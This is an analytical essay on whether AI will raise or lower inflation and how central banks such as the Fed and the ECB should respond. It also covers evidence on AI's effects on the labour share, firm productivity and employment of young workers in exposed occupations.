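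Firms also have to spend time and money redesigning their work before they benefit from a new technology. Lane cited research by Erik Brynjolfsson, an economist at Stanford, and colleagues on the "productivity J-curve", in which measured productivity first dips and then rises. This supports Warsh's warning about backward-looking data, since a boom could still follow disappointing figures today, though such figures would be equally compatible with no boom.

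### Mistaking a boom for higher capacity

Schnabel's main concern was that central banks might support growth by mistakenly assuming the economy had spare capacity. In the 1960s and 1970s many kept policy loose to sustain growth and employment, often under political pressure. Inflation rose sharply, and they had to raise rates so much to stop it that unemployment surged.

Faulty estimates of productivity contributed to this. Growth in output per hour slowed in the early 1970s, and officials were slow to recognise it. The economist Athanasios Orphanides re-examined the figures the Fed had used at the time and found that it had greatly overestimated how much the economy could produce. The Fed therefore thought the economy had idle workers and factories when it was already close to its limits.

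Suppose a central bank believes potential output is growing by 3% a year when it is really growing by 2%, and it lets spending grow at the higher rate. After three years, aggregate demand exceeds capacity by about 3%. This mistake is easier to make during an investment boom, because output, profits and share prices all rise at first, whether or not AI eventually delivers the expected growth. Hetzel suggests watching for strain in other indicators, such as slower deliveries from suppliers, falling inventories and growing order books.

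He also warns that if AI displaces workers whose skills no longer match the vacancies, lower interest rates will not help them find new work quickly. During the pandemic, the Fed treated similar unemployment as a sign of weak demand and stimulated an economy that could not produce more. In Hetzel's account, this led to the inflation of 2022 and 2023. He recognises that AI, unlike the pandemic, should raise the economy's capacity.

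The opposite error also does harm. If potential output grows by 3% a year and the central bank allows only 2%, after three years the economy is producing about 3% less than it could. The loss may also grow, because tight policy can slow the expansion of capacity. Washington Examiner's *Kevin Warsh just challenged the Fed's artificial speed limit on US growth* argued that a Fed which underestimated capacity could restrain the investment and hiring that expand it. A company that cancels a factory because credit is too expensive may not build it when rates fall. Schnabel accepted that rapid investment might be an early sign of higher capacity, and that central banks should take the possibility seriously.

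She did not think they needed to cut rates to do so. If faster productivity growth raises the natural rate of interest, a central bank that holds its own rate steady is already giving the economy more support, unless inflation falls just as fast. Philip Jefferson, the Fed's vice chair, went further in November, saying that AI could lead to *higher* interest rates over time even if inflation declined, because firms would want to borrow more to invest (Rugaber, 2026, *Fed Chairman Warsh grapples with AI's potential economic impact*). If he is right, AI could lower inflation, as Warsh claims, without making room for lower interest rates.

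In 2026 the danger of overestimating capacity looks greater. At Jackson Hole, Warsh reported that American investment in equipment and intangible assets such as software had grown by around 9% in a year and that banks were lending to businesses on fairly easy terms. He said that housing and farming were under strain, but that he would be "hard pressed" to call financial conditions restrictive overall. It is hard to argue that interest rates were choking off the AI boom. Inflation had also been above the Fed's 2% target for 65 months, so a further overshoot risked convincing people that it would stay above target.

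### Warsh as chair

In office, Warsh has remained optimistic about AI but has not based rate cuts on it. In July he told a Senate committee that the AI investment boom would probably raise measured prices over the following 12 months, according to Axios' *Warsh* (2026). He argued that a one-time rise need not be inflationary, because producers respond to higher prices by supplying more, and said it was up to the Fed whether the rise became inflation. For example, if devices that make up 1% of household spending become 20% more expensive, inflation is 0.2 percentage points higher for a year and then returns to its previous rate, as long as the increase does not spread to wages and other prices.

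Others at the Fed had warned against waiting for AI to help. Alberto Musalem, president of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, said in May that it would be "risky to rely on the prospect of higher productivity growth" (Axios, *Fed officials warn AI's economic costs may arrive faster than benefits*, 2026).

On 16 September, five days before Panetta's speech, the Fed's committee voted unanimously to raise its rate by a quarter of a point, to between 3.75% and 4%. CBS News' *What the Fed's interest rate hike reveals about Warsh, Trump and inflation* (2026) noted that it was the first rise in more than three years. In *Transcript of Chairman Warsh's Press Conference Opening Statement*, Warsh (2026) said that productivity growth was strong and inflation was too high. The committee's median forecast had inflation falling from 3.7% in 2026 to 2.3% in 2027 with the interest rate at 4.1% at the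 end of both years, so most members evidently expected inflation to come down without lower rates. Warsh submitted no forecast of his own, and in October the committee left the rate unchanged.

Not everyone thinks Warsh has changed his mind. Ethan Harris argued in his newsletter post *My Warsh decoder ring* that Warsh's frequent praise of productivity-led growth preserved the argument for rate cuts, even though Warsh no longer made it openly. Levin (2026), in *Warsh's AI optimism may box him in at the Fed*, treated the view that AI will lower inflation as a long-run bet, at a time when AI was adding to inflation. The two readings are compatible, since a Fed chair can expect AI to lower inflation in 2030 and still raise rates in 2026.

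Warsh has also moved closer to Panetta's question of who gains from AI. At Jackson Hole he asked how much of the surplus from AI would go at first to the owners of scarce assets, such as AI companies, chipmakers and energy producers, and how much would later reach other businesses and consumers. In November he described three scenarios, which he said were not forecasts. In the most favourable one, AI raises productivity and both workers and owners of capital benefit widely. In another, growth is also above its long-run average, but AI displaces some workers and unemployment rises. In the third, share prices fall, the economy slows and the expected productivity gains never come.

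The first two scenarios differ largely in whether AI complements workers or replaces them, as Panetta's two paths do. Both have strong growth, so the size of the productivity gain is not enough to tell them apart. But Warsh applied the distinction to employment and, as Rugaber pointed out, did not mention inflation. Many of his colleagues did, blaming data centre construction for pushing up the prices of chips, electricity and copper. They were signalling support for further rate rises, including one in December.

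## The view that AI raises spending before it raises output

A view opposed to Warsh's is that AI raises inflation first. The most visible support for it is the data centres that his colleagues blamed for making chips, electricity and copper more expensive. Households and firms may also spend more now because they expect gains later, and the companies building AI compete with other buyers for materials, power and skilled workers. Early spending by households depends on who expects to gain, but the demand for chips and power does not, so some of this pressure would exist even if Panetta's distinction between workers and owners made no difference.

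### Spending income that has yet to arrive

Lane's "natural benchmark" was a case in which people foresee their gains from AI and start spending them at once, but he did not find this realistic.

The effect can be large. Suppose a household earns €40,000 a year and expects AI to raise its annual income by €400 every year for ten years, to €44,000. If it regards the gain as permanent and can borrow freely at 3% after inflation, it can afford to spend about €3,400 more a year, or more than 8% of its current income, before any of the extra income arrives.

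Few households behave like this, and few banks would lend to them if they tried. Lane's own doubts began with habit. In the models he cited, people judge what they consume partly against what they are used to, so their satisfaction depends on

*this year's consumption − h × last year's consumption,*

where h lies between zero and one. A family that jumps straight to a higher standard of living soon takes it for granted, and does better to raise its spending gradually. Uncertainty also holds people back. A forecast that national income will rise by 10% tells a translator little about her own pay, which may double or disappear.

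Spending is also delayed if people are slow to notice that their incomes are growing faster. Suppose AI raises the trend growth of incomes from 1% to 2%, and each year people close a fifth of the gap between the growth they expect and the actual trend. After three years they expect growth of about 1.5%, and after five years about 1.7%. By then the economy is already producing more, and spending rises after output rather than before it.

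These are good reasons to expect most households to be slow to raise their spending. They apply less well to firms, because a technology company that waits for proof may lose chips and grid connections to its rivals.

### Expected and unexpected booms

Austan Goolsbee, president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, put more weight on expectations than Lane did. He made this argument on 8 May 2026 at a conference of the Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford University. According to the conference summary (Hoover Institution, 2026), he used a standard model in which households plan ahead to examine how a productivity boom would affect interest rates. If the boom surprises people, inflation falls and the central bank can cut rates. If people expect the boom, they spend more right away, before capacity has grown, and the bank has to raise rates.

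Two textbook formulas show why the answers differ. In simple models,

*r-star ≈ impatience + γ × expected growth in consumption,*

where γ measures how much people dislike ups and downs in their spending. If γ is one and people come to expect consumption to grow by one percentage point more each year, r-star rises by one point. Someone who expects to be richer sees little reason to save, and only a higher interest rate will persuade her. Central banks' behaviour, meanwhile, roughly follows what economists call a Taylor rule:

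*interest rate = r-star + inflation + ½ × (inflation − target) + ½ × (output gap),*

where the output gap is the percentage by which output exceeds potential output.

With r-star at 0.5%, inflation at its 2% target and no output gap, the rule gives an interest rate of 2.5%. In an invented example, an unexpected boom lowers inflation to 1.4% and raises output to 0.4% above potential, so the rule gives 1.8%. If people expect the boom instead, r-star might rise to 1.5% and inflation to 2.2%, with the same output gap, and the rule would give 4%. The higher r-star accounts for one percentage point of the rise from 2.5% to 4%, so a central bank that watched only inflation and output would miss most of the rise at first. In Goolsbee's model, waiting for inflation to appear made the outcome worse.

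Goolsbee thought AI looked more like the expected kind of productivity boom. Surveys put the gain at roughly one percentage point of productivity growth a year over the next decade, so most of it is still to come. Axios' *Why an AI productivity boom could justify higher rates* (2026) presented his disagreement with Warsh as a question of whether 2026 resembles 1995 or 1999. In the mid-1990s the gains surprised nearly everyone, so Greenspan could wait to raise rates. By 1999 investors were counting on the gains, and in 2026 business leaders take an AI boom even more for granted. Reuters reported that Goolsbee repeated the warning later in May for a Bank of Japan conference and added that a supply shock, such as higher oil prices, makes the problem worse.

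But people have a reason to spend early only if they expect some of the gain for themselves, and a person can expect AI to make the economy more productive without expecting a raise. Goolsbee also conceded in discussion that uncertainty about the size of the gains might justify waiting to see them before reacting, which is close to Lane's position.

### The BIS model

The fullest attempt to work through both cases is *The impact of artificial intelligence on output and inflation* (Aldasoro, Doerr and colleagues, 2024), a paper from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which central banks own. The paper models the American economy as many industries that buy from one another. Households work, consume and save, firms set prices and invest, and the central bank sets interest rates by a Taylor-type rule.

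They adapted an existing index to decide how much AI helps each industry. The index starts from a survey on whether each of ten uses of AI, such as translation or image recognition, relates to each of 52 abilities people need at work. An occupation that relies on many of the affected abilities counts as highly exposed, and so does an industry that employs many people in such occupations. Finance and insurance ranked near the top, and farming and transport ranked near the bottom.

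They then assumed that AI raises productivity growth for ten years. Elfsbacka-Schmöller (2024), in a *Discussion* of the paper, gave the boost as 1.5% a year, which compounds to about 16%. In the long run GDP rises by 35%, more than twice as much, because firms install more capital and industries get cheaper inputs from one another.

Aldasoro and his co-authors ran the model twice, changing only whether people foresee the productivity gains from AI. In the first run, nobody does. Capacity grows before spending does, inflation falls, and the central bank cuts its rate. As incomes and investment rise, demand catches up with capacity and overtakes it. Inflation then rises moderately above where it started, and the bank raises its rate above the original level. In the second run, people know from the start how productive AI will become. They immediately consume more at the expense of investment,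 which takes time to pick up. Output grows more slowly at first than in the first run, and inflation rises at once. The economy ends up in the same place in both runs.

The size of these effects depends on the assumed gain of 1.5% a year, which Elfsbacka-Schmöller called ad hoc. If the gain were 0.3% a year, close to the lower estimates that Lane compared, it would total about 3% over ten years instead of 16%, and inflation would move much less in either direction.

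In *The impact of artificial intelligence on output and inflation*, output also grew twice as much when AI improved the industries that make consumer goods as when it improved those that make investment goods. Whether AI augmented labour or capital made little difference. This result is weak evidence against Panetta's claim because the model omits the displacement of workers, as Elfsbacka-Schmöller pointed out. Elfsbacka-Schmöller added that lasting unemployment could weaken demand so much that central banks would struggle to raise inflation to target.

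A few months later, the four economists and a colleague addressed part of this in a shorter paper, *Artificial intelligence, labour markets and inflation* (Aldasoro, Doerr and colleagues, 2024). They argued that the worse the match between displaced workers' skills and the new jobs, the longer those workers stay unemployed and the longer AI holds inflation down.

In its annual report for 2024, the BIS thought the first run more realistic, because earlier technologies of this kind had initially lowered inflation. Two years later its economists leaned the other way. In *AI and the global economy*, Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues (2026) wrote that AI could raise inflation before lowering it, and that the upward effect might already be emerging, though modestly. By then investors had spent three years pricing in the gains, and higher share prices can raise consumption even among people who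 have not thought about productivity.

The boom of 2025 and 2026 fits neither run well. Firms have invested heavily before most of the productivity gains have arrived, whereas in the second run consumption jumps and investment lags. The model doesn't reproduce this early investment because in it AI raises productivity without anyone first having to build data centres.

### Four long-run scenarios

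The BIS returned to the question in June 2026, in the first chapter of its annual report. *Progress and peril* (2026) includes a new model with two kinds of household, workers and owners of capital, who spend different shares of their income. Firms can automate more and more tasks, but they invest in automation only if they expect enough customers. The model has four possible outcomes, depending on how far automation can go and how much innovation relies on consumers' spending.

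| Scenario | Growth | r-star |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | Stays at about 2% a year | Unchanged |
| Limited productivity boost | Permanently higher by a fixed amount | Higher |
| AI that improves itself | Keeps accelerating | Higher |
| Demand bottleneck | Rises, then falls below its old trend | Rises, then falls below its old level |

The BIS expects pressure on medium-term inflation to move in the same direction as r-star. In the demand bottleneck, automation shifts income from workers, who would have spent it in shops and restaurants, into more AI. Firms eventually foresee a shrinking market and stop automating. Inflationary pressure comes first, followed by disinflation.

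This view is much closer to Panetta's argument than the 2024 model is, because the outcome depends on who receives the income and what they do with it. But the order of events differs from his automation path, on which he thought disinflation could come sooner. If firms invest heavily to automate, workers' weaker spending may not show up in prices until that investment slows.

### Data centres, chips and electricity

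According to the BIS, the five biggest American cloud companies are set to spend more than $1 trillion on AI over 2025 and 2026 combined. Spending on data centres, the equipment inside them and factories for IT products has already reached 0.8% of GDP in the United States and more than 1% in Australia.

The BIS cites some estimates that AI-related investment added about one percentage point to American growth in 2025. Those estimates must use a wider definition than spending on data centres and IT factories, which came to less than 1% of GDP in total. Much of the equipment is also imported from Asia, and imports add nothing to demand for American output. In a February speech, *Trade and finance in a fragmented world*, Panetta (2026) said the AI boom was the main reason world growth was strong in 2025, at 3.3%, half a point above the forecast. AI-related goods accounted for more than half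 of the increase in world trade.

AI investment adds to growth only while it is rising, but its pressure on prices depends on how high it is. If it rises from 1% to 2% of an economy's output, it adds about one percentage point to growth that year. If it then stays at 2%, it adds nothing more to growth, but firms still need as many electricians, transformers and chips every year, so prices can stay under pressure.

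Chips show this most clearly. In July Panetta described bottlenecks in advanced semiconductors, higher prices and "exceptional" margins for producers. One cause is that AI companies have increased their investment far more than chipmakers have. Chipmakers also need helium for cooling, and the closure of the Strait of Hormuz in March 2026 cut off supplies from Qatar, on which many Asian economies rely. The energy shock and the AI boom therefore raised some of the same prices. Panetta expected the margins to shrink if new factories, new competitors or different technology expanded supply.

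Power supply takes longer to expand. Lane cited two estimates from 2025 of how AI could affect energy prices before supply catches up. Two researchers at the ECB considered an extreme case in which gas-fired power stations met all the electricity demand of AI data centres. Gas prices in Europe and Asia would then rise by about 9% by 2026, but AI data centres would account for only about two percentage points of that rise. Economists at the International Monetary Fund estimated that AI could raise American electricity prices by 8.6% by 2030.

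The war has made the gas estimate almost impossible to check, because its effects on energy prices would hide an AI effect of two percentage points. Damage to Qatar's plants cut its capacity to export liquefied gas by 17%, and full recovery may take up to five years. Oil prices rose by 67% in less than two weeks. The electricity estimate covers another four years, though by June the BIS judged that demand for computing was already putting upward pressure on electricity prices.

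Even if the IMF estimate is right, the direct effect on inflation would be small. Electricity makes up about 2.5% of what American consumers buy, so an 8.6% rise in its price would add about 0.2% to consumer prices over five years, or about 0.04 percentage points a year. Businesses would also pass on some of their own higher electricity bills, but the effect on inflation would have to be several times larger than this to matter much to a central bank.

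### Dearer chips are not the same as inflation

A rise in some prices causes general inflation only if slower growth or falls in other prices do not offset it. Suppose households spend 100 in total, including 3 on electricity. If the price of electricity rises by 10% and they use as much as before, it costs them 3.3. If their total spending stays the same, they have 96.7 left for everything else instead of 97, so other sellers have to cut their prices by about 0.3% or sell less. If they cut their prices, electricity becomes more expensive relative to everything else, but the average price does not rise.

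Some of the evidence comes from US export prices, which have risen markedly since 2023 for goods with a high AI content but have stayed flat or fallen for other goods. Consumers buy few of the AI-related goods directly. A chip used in a data centre counts as investment and is not included in the consumer price index, although more expensive memory chips can raise the prices of phones and laptops.

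Kenneth Rogoff, an economist at Harvard, said at the Hoover Institution's conference that he was sceptical that AI lowers inflation, because over the long run the Fed determines inflation whatever technology does. The same reasoning applies to the claim that AI raises inflation. Rogoff thinks AI instead changes the inflation-adjusted interest rate, which should rise so that people save enough to pay for the investment.

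But the example assumed that total spending stays the same, and AI investment seems to be adding to it. In Aldasoro and colleagues' comparison of 32 countries, those better prepared for AI had higher total investment, so the boom does not seem to have displaced housing or public works. AI firms also raised $243 billion from bonds in 2025, up from $79 billion in 2023. A company that borrows to build a data centre does not have to cut its other spending, though its lenders might otherwise have financed something else. Because firms are reluctant to cut prices and wages, a shortage in one sector can raise average prices for a year or two before other sectors adjust.

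Abo-Zaid (2026) estimated that AI added about 0.2 percentage points a year to US inflation between 2007 and 2025, with a growing effect in recent years. He used a quarterly index that combined AI patents, investment, data-centre activity and the use of AI equipment, and also found higher inflation in the sectors most exposed to AI. The estimate is suggestive at best, because firms invest more in technology when the economy is strong and prices rise faster then too, so it is difficult to separate AI's effect from that of a strong economy. If the estimate is roughly right, AI explains only a small part of a US inflation rate of about 3.6%.

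### What happens if investment stops

The overall effect would reverse if companies stopped building. Halving American spending on data centres and IT factories would directly cut demand by 0.4% of GDP, though part of that loss would fall on foreign suppliers. Lower share prices would also reduce consumption. Capacity would not shrink along with spending, because the finished data centres would remain.

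Caballero's 2026 paper, *Speculative Growth and the "AI bubble"*, models how such a reversal could happen. As Lane summarised it, the economy can settle in more than one state, depending partly on what investors expect. The investment surge sustains itself and justifies the investors' optimism, because the new capital earns income for owners who save a lot, and their savings help finance still more capital.

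The same loop can also work in reverse. If enough investors lose confidence, funding disappears, the capital never gets built and the pessimists are proved right, even if the technology is as good as before. The inflationary phase can end in success, once capital is abundant, or in a crash, and demand for investment weakens in both cases. The model also gives the distribution of income a role that it did not have in Panetta's argument, as reported. A shift of income towards high-saving owners weakens consumption but also finances the boom.

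The BIS takes the possibility of a crash seriously. The cloud companies' commitments are growing faster than their earnings, partly because each company expects only a few winners. The BIS compared the boom with the canal and railway manias of the 1830s and 1840s, electrification in the 1920s and the dotcom years. Each rested on a real breakthrough, attracted more capital than the returns could justify and ended in recession. These cases are limited evidence of how the AI boom will end, because the BIS picked booms that ended badly. Tyler Goodspeed, a former White House economist who has studied 132 American and British recessions since 1700, told the Hoover conference that nothing about a recession can be predicted from the shape of the expansion before it.

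Inflation might not fall if AI disappoints, either. In *Can AI Optimism Raise Inflation?*, an article for the St. Louis Fed, Faria-e-Castro and Ozkan (2026) use a model in which good news about AI raises inflation at once. If the expected gains then arrive, potential output grows and inflation declines. If they do not, the demand that built up during the optimistic phase persists without the capacity to meet it, and the economy has a long period of weak growth and high inflation.

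They had some reason to consider the bad case. Between the launch of ChatGPT in late 2022 and the end of 2025, American productivity grew by 1.11% a year, on a measure that excludes gains from adding equipment or using it more intensively. That was slightly below the historical average of 1.23%, and growth over the last four quarters was only 0.32%. But the figures end before the rapid progress of 2026, and firms still reorganising their work would show little gain yet.

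In both Caballero's crash and the St. Louis Fed's bad case, people expected too much of AI, but inflation falls in the first and rises in the second. The difference is how quickly spending falls. If lenders withdraw and share prices collapse, demand drops faster than the shortfall in expected capacity builds up, and the central bank can cut rates, as the Fed did in 2001. If households and firms scale back their spending plans only slowly, the Fed has to keep rates high while growth stagnates.

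## Are the gains going to workers or to owners of capital?

If AI is mainly creating new tasks, the first of Panetta's two paths, employers should be hiring and pay should keep up with output. If it is mainly automating work, income should be moving from workers to owners of capital. Nordqvist linked the speech to recent American figures, which show workers receiving the smallest share of output on record, but most of the fall in their share probably had little to do with AI.

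### The American labour share

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) put the labour share at 53.0% in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947. The figure covers businesses outside farming, which produce about three quarters of American GDP. S&P Global (2026) put the average at 62.4% in the 1980s, 61.7% in the 1990s and 55.5% since the start of 2020.

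Most of the fall in the labor share came too early for generative AI to have caused it. According to *The Post‑COVID Decline in the Labor Share* (2026), a post on the New York Fed's Liberty Street Economics blog, the share stayed near 63% through the late 20th century. It began a long decline in the early 2000s, dropped sharply during the global financial crisis and steadied in the 2010s. After the pandemic it fell again, to 1.6 percentage points below its earlier level. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, so AI can account for only part of this last and smallest drop.

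The business cycle also explains some of the fall in the labour share. Before 2000, the share usually rose in a recession, when firms kept more staff than their sales justified. It fell during the recovery, then rose again late in the expansion, once workers were scarce. After the recessions of 2001 and 2008, that late rise barely happened. The New York Fed's economists think the path since the pandemic looks like the older pattern, though the expansion would have to last longer for the share to recover.

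The labour share of a whole economy can also fall without changing at any employer. Suppose hospitals pay out 80% of their output to workers and chipmakers pay out 40%, and each produces half of total output. The overall share is 60%. If chipmakers grow to 60% of output, it drops to 56%. Liberty Street Economics checked for such shifts across 14 sectors and found that changes within sectors explained the entire fall in the labour share between 2019 and 2024. Automation would produce that result, but so would higher profit margins. The sectors are also so broad that a shift from furniture-making to chipmaking counts as a change within manufacturing.

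### Two quarters with different causes

The labour share fell in the second and third quarters of 2026, for different reasons. The table combines the Bureau's figures for the business sector with the change in the labour share from *Business Sector* (2026), a series in FRED, the St. Louis Fed's database. All figures are annual rates, meaning the change if the quarter's pace lasted a year.

| | Second quarter | Third quarter |
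|---|---|---|
| Hourly pay | +3.8% | +3.1% |
| Output per hour | +2.0% | +4.1% |
| Unit labour cost | +1.8% | −0.9% |
| Labour share | −4.9% | −2.9% |
| Implied rise in firms' prices | About 7% | About 2% |

The last row is the growth in unit labour cost minus the growth in the labour share. Prices rose much faster than pay in the second quarter, after the conflict in the Middle East made oil more expensive. The United States produces a lot of oil and gas, and higher prices raise producers' profits without requiring them to hire many more people. In the third quarter, prices rose more slowly, and the labour share fell because output per hour grew faster than pay.

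The labour share fell in both quarters, but a central bank would read the two falls in opposite ways. In the spring the share fell because inflation was high, and in the summer it fell while labour costs were helping to bring inflation down. The summer's jump in productivity is weak evidence of AI's effect, because quarterly figures are erratic. Over the full year, output per hour outside farming grew by 2.1%, slightly below its average since 1947.

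The figures also change after publication. The Bureau of Labor Statistics first put the labour share for the second quarter at 52.8%, then a record low. In November the Bureau revised its data back to 2021, and 53.0% became the new record low, so the revised second-quarter figure must have been higher, probably about 53.4%. A revision of half a point or more is large compared with the 1.6 points that the share had lost since the pandemic.

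### Profits without automation

Firms can also increase their owners' share without automating anything, by widening their margins. Roytburg (2026) reported in *‘I don’t think there’s a floor’*, for Fortune, that American profit margins reached a record 14.9% of GDP in the second quarter. Gregory Daco, chief economist of the consultancy EY-Parthenon, told her that the productivity gains behind the gap between profits and pay largely predate the AI boom. Her article attributed them to a decade of older automation, investment, and restraint in hiring after firms overhired following the pandemic. Daco still expected labour's share to keep falling while gains were concentrated in a few firms, and he did not think it would stop at 50%. The 1990s offer a more hopeful precedent, because a few technology companies took the early profits then too, but cheaper software spread through the economy and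 wages rose afterwards.

Some of the record profits come from selling AI, as with the chip producers' exceptional margins. These profits move income to owners of capital without taking tasks away from workers at the firms that buy from them. The labour share falls, as it does on Panetta's automation path, but those workers have no new reason to fear for their jobs and save more.

### Europe's labour share and AI patents

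European and American figures for workers' share of income are hard to compare because they treat the self-employed differently. A plumber with her own business is paid partly for her work and partly for the use of her van and tools, and statisticians have to decide how to divide the money. The American figure includes an estimate of what self-employed people earn by working, while a common European measure counts only employees' pay. If a translator leaves an agency's payroll and does the same work as a freelancer, the European measure falls even if her income does not.

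On that narrower measure, the labour share across European regions averaged 51.8% between 2000 and 2017, according to *AI innovation and the labor share in European regions* (Minniti, Prettner and Venturini, 2025). This is close to the American 53.0% only by coincidence, because the two figures use different definitions. The European share generally declined over the period, apart from a temporary peak during the financial crisis, when output fell faster than pay. The economic cycle has also affected European incomes more recently. In February Panetta said that a recovery in real incomes had supported the euro area's growth of about 1.5%, which suggests that pay was still catching up with earlier inflation.

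Minniti and his co-authors tried to isolate AI's effect. They counted applications to the European Patent Office for AI inventions, such as image and speech recognition, in 273 regions. They then tested whether a region's labour share fell as its stock of AI patents per worker grew. They controlled for permanent differences between regions and for shocks that hit all regions at once, and in some versions also for productivity, investment and patents in other technologies.

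When a region's AI patents doubled, its labour share ended up 0.5% to 1.6% lower. From a starting share of 52%, that is a fall of roughly 0.3 to 0.8 percentage points. The estimated total effect of AI over the period was smaller, between 0.09 and 0.31 points. In a column for general readers, *AI and the Distribution of Income Between Capital and Labour*, Minniti, Prettner and colleagues (2026) gave the effect of a doubling as 0.5 to 1.6 percentage *points*. That would be about twice the paper's estimate, which is a percentage of the share itself.

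Workers with medium and high levels of education lost the most, mainly through lower pay. Workers with little education also lost pay, but slightly more of them had jobs, which offset part of the loss. This matches a theory the paper draws on. Industrial robots do work that less educated people used to do, which lowers those people's wages and can raise graduates' wages. AI does cognitive work, so it may have the opposite effect. Inequality among workers could then narrow while workers as a group lose ground to owners of capital.

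The column adds that productivity did not rise enough to make up for the shift in income. If so, AI in those years resembled the "so-so" automation that worries Acemoglu and Restrepo. In July, Lane cited the column to support his point that capital-augmenting AI would send the gains to owners of capital.

The study by Minniti and his co-authors is weak evidence for a claim about AI in 2026. Its data end in 2017 and leave out generative AI. Patents show where people invent AI, which may not be where firms use it. In half the regions the stock of AI patents was below one per million workers, so the result depends heavily on a few centres of innovation. Those places also tend to have large technology companies that employ few people for their size, and the study lists the rise of such companies as another possible reason for workers' lower share of income.

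Studies of employment from the same period also reach different conclusions. Albanesi, Dias da Silva and Jimeno, in *Reports of artificial intelligence ending human labour may be greatly exaggerated*, found that AI-enabled automation was associated with higher employment in most of the European countries they examined. The size of the effect varied a lot, perhaps because of differences in education, competition and employment protection. Minniti and his co-authors cite a study of American commuting zones between 2000 and 2020 that found AI reduced employment. Europe's labour share could still have fallen while employment rose, if pay per worker grew more slowly than output per worker.

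### What happened at European firms that adopted AI

Studies of individual firms give a closer view of the decision that matters for Panetta, which is whether an employer uses AI to replace people. But they have to account for the fact that well-run, growing firms are more likely to buy AI, and would probably have become more productive and raised pay without it.

Aldasoro and colleagues (2026), in *AI adoption, productivity and employment*, a BIS working paper, dealt with this by matching each European firm with similar American ones and looking at how many of those had adopted AI. Their survey and accounting data covered more than 12,000 non-financial firms in the EU and the United States. A European manager's skill or a national subsidy cannot affect what American firms do, so the American adoption rate should reflect how useful AI is to that type of firm.

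An invented example shows how this produces an estimate. Suppose European firms whose American counterparts use AI heavily are 30 percentage points more likely to use AI than other European firms, and their output per worker is 1.2% higher. If AI is the only reason for the difference in output per worker, adopting it raises a firm's output per worker by 1.2% ÷ 0.3 = 4%.

The actual estimate was also 4%. Employment did not change in the short run, and workers at firms that adopted AI earned higher wages. The productivity gain came from capital deepening, meaning each worker had more equipment and software. Training and spending on software and data increased the gain. In February Panetta cited the study when he explained why AI was doing less for Europe's economy than for America's.

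The method depends on American adoption being related to European productivity only through the European firm's own use of AI. That may not be true, because firms suited to AI, in both America and Europe, may also benefit from cheaper cloud computing or growing demand for digital services. Those gains would then be counted as effects of AI.

Even a correct estimate would not fully answer Panetta's question. Higher wages benefit workers, but they would need a raise of about 4% to keep their share of the firm's output. If pay rose by 2%, a labour share of 60% would fall to about 58.8%. A study of firms that adopt AI can also miss jobs lost at other firms. For example, an agency that uses AI to win customers may keep all its translators while a rival without AI lets some go.

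The ECB's own surveys give a similar picture of employment. In his March speech, Lane reported that AI use had so far made no difference to employment among the roughly 5,000 firms in a regular ECB survey. Firms that used AI intensively had added jobs, and those using it for research and development accounted for the increase. But only 7% of firms made significant use of AI, so the results are a poor guide to what will happen when the rest do. Very large companies, however, told the ECB separately that AI-enabled streamlining was one of the main reasons they expected to hire little, even though their business was improving. Large companies can hold back hiring for some time before the effect is visible in a survey of firms of all sizes.

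Data on whole industries do not show job losses yet either. A team including Jonas Jessen found that industries in Europe and the United States that had adopted more AI had recently seen faster productivity growth, but found no clear link between AI adoption and employment. They did not claim that AI had caused the faster growth.

### Young workers in exposed jobs

The strongest evidence for automation comes from American payrolls. In August 2025 Brynjolfsson and two Stanford colleagues, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen, reported that young people were losing ground in occupations where AI could do much of the work. The paper started a debate that continues. A year later, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) extended the data to June 2026.

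They used records from ADP, a payroll company. Their main sample follows the same firms month by month from January 2021 and covers 3.5 to 5 million employees. They ranked occupations by how much of the work a language model could help with or take over, divided them into five groups, and compared employment in each group with its level in November 2022, when ChatGPT came out.

Across all ages they found no sign of widespread job losses. Employment grew by about 6% overall and by about 4% in the most exposed group. Among people aged 22 to 25, however, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. Relative to the less exposed occupations, that leaves

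*0.89 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 0.81,*

or a shortfall of 19%. It was 15% a year earlier. Older workers in the same occupations had no comparable shortfall.

Firms were hiring fewer young people rather than dismissing them more often. Base pay barely changed, though the data leave out bonuses and shares. Minniti and his co-authors had found nearly the opposite in Europe, where graduates lost pay and kept their jobs. The difference may come from the technology or the labour market, but timing is also a plausible reason, because a firm can stop hiring graduates within months, whereas pay may take years to fall behind.

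To see whether automation was responsible, Brynjolfsson and colleagues used Anthropic's data on requests to its Claude models, which separate requests where Claude takes over a task from those where it helps a person do one. Young people's employment had fallen in occupations where Claude more often took over tasks. Where AI mainly helped people, employment was flat or rising, especially among experienced workers. The two kinds of use are close to Panetta's own distinction, and both of his paths appear in the same payroll data. But the classification is imperfect. If a senior lawyer drafts a contract with Claude, the conversation counts as helping her, even if she no longer needs the junior colleague who used to write the first version.

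Critics have concentrated on whether AI caused the gap at all. The most exposed occupations employ many graduates, and graduates may have struggled for other reasons. In a version of the comparison that allows for this, the difference between the most and the least exposed group shrinks:

| What the comparison allows for | Difference in employment growth, ages 22–25 |
|---|---|
| Nothing | −17.9 points |
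| Share of graduates in the occupation | −9.1 points |
| Graduates, interest rates and remote work | −8.0 points |

The last estimate's margin of error runs from a fall of about 19 points to a rise of about 3, so the true change could be zero.

The smaller figures may not be right, though. If AI is especially good at the kind of knowledge people learn at university, then allowing for education removes part of AI's effect. Brynjolfsson and his co-authors also found a similar gap in jobs that don't require a degree. Interest rates and remote work explain little by themselves.

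Several other studies from 2026 found that exposed and less exposed occupations were already diverging before ChatGPT, particularly during the pandemic. Brynjolfsson and colleagues accept this, but reply that the exposed occupations had returned to roughly their earlier relative position by November 2022, so the later decline cannot simply be the pandemic's effects wearing off. American hiring has also been weak in general, and young people are vulnerable whenever firms neither hire nor fire, because they are the ones who need to be hired.

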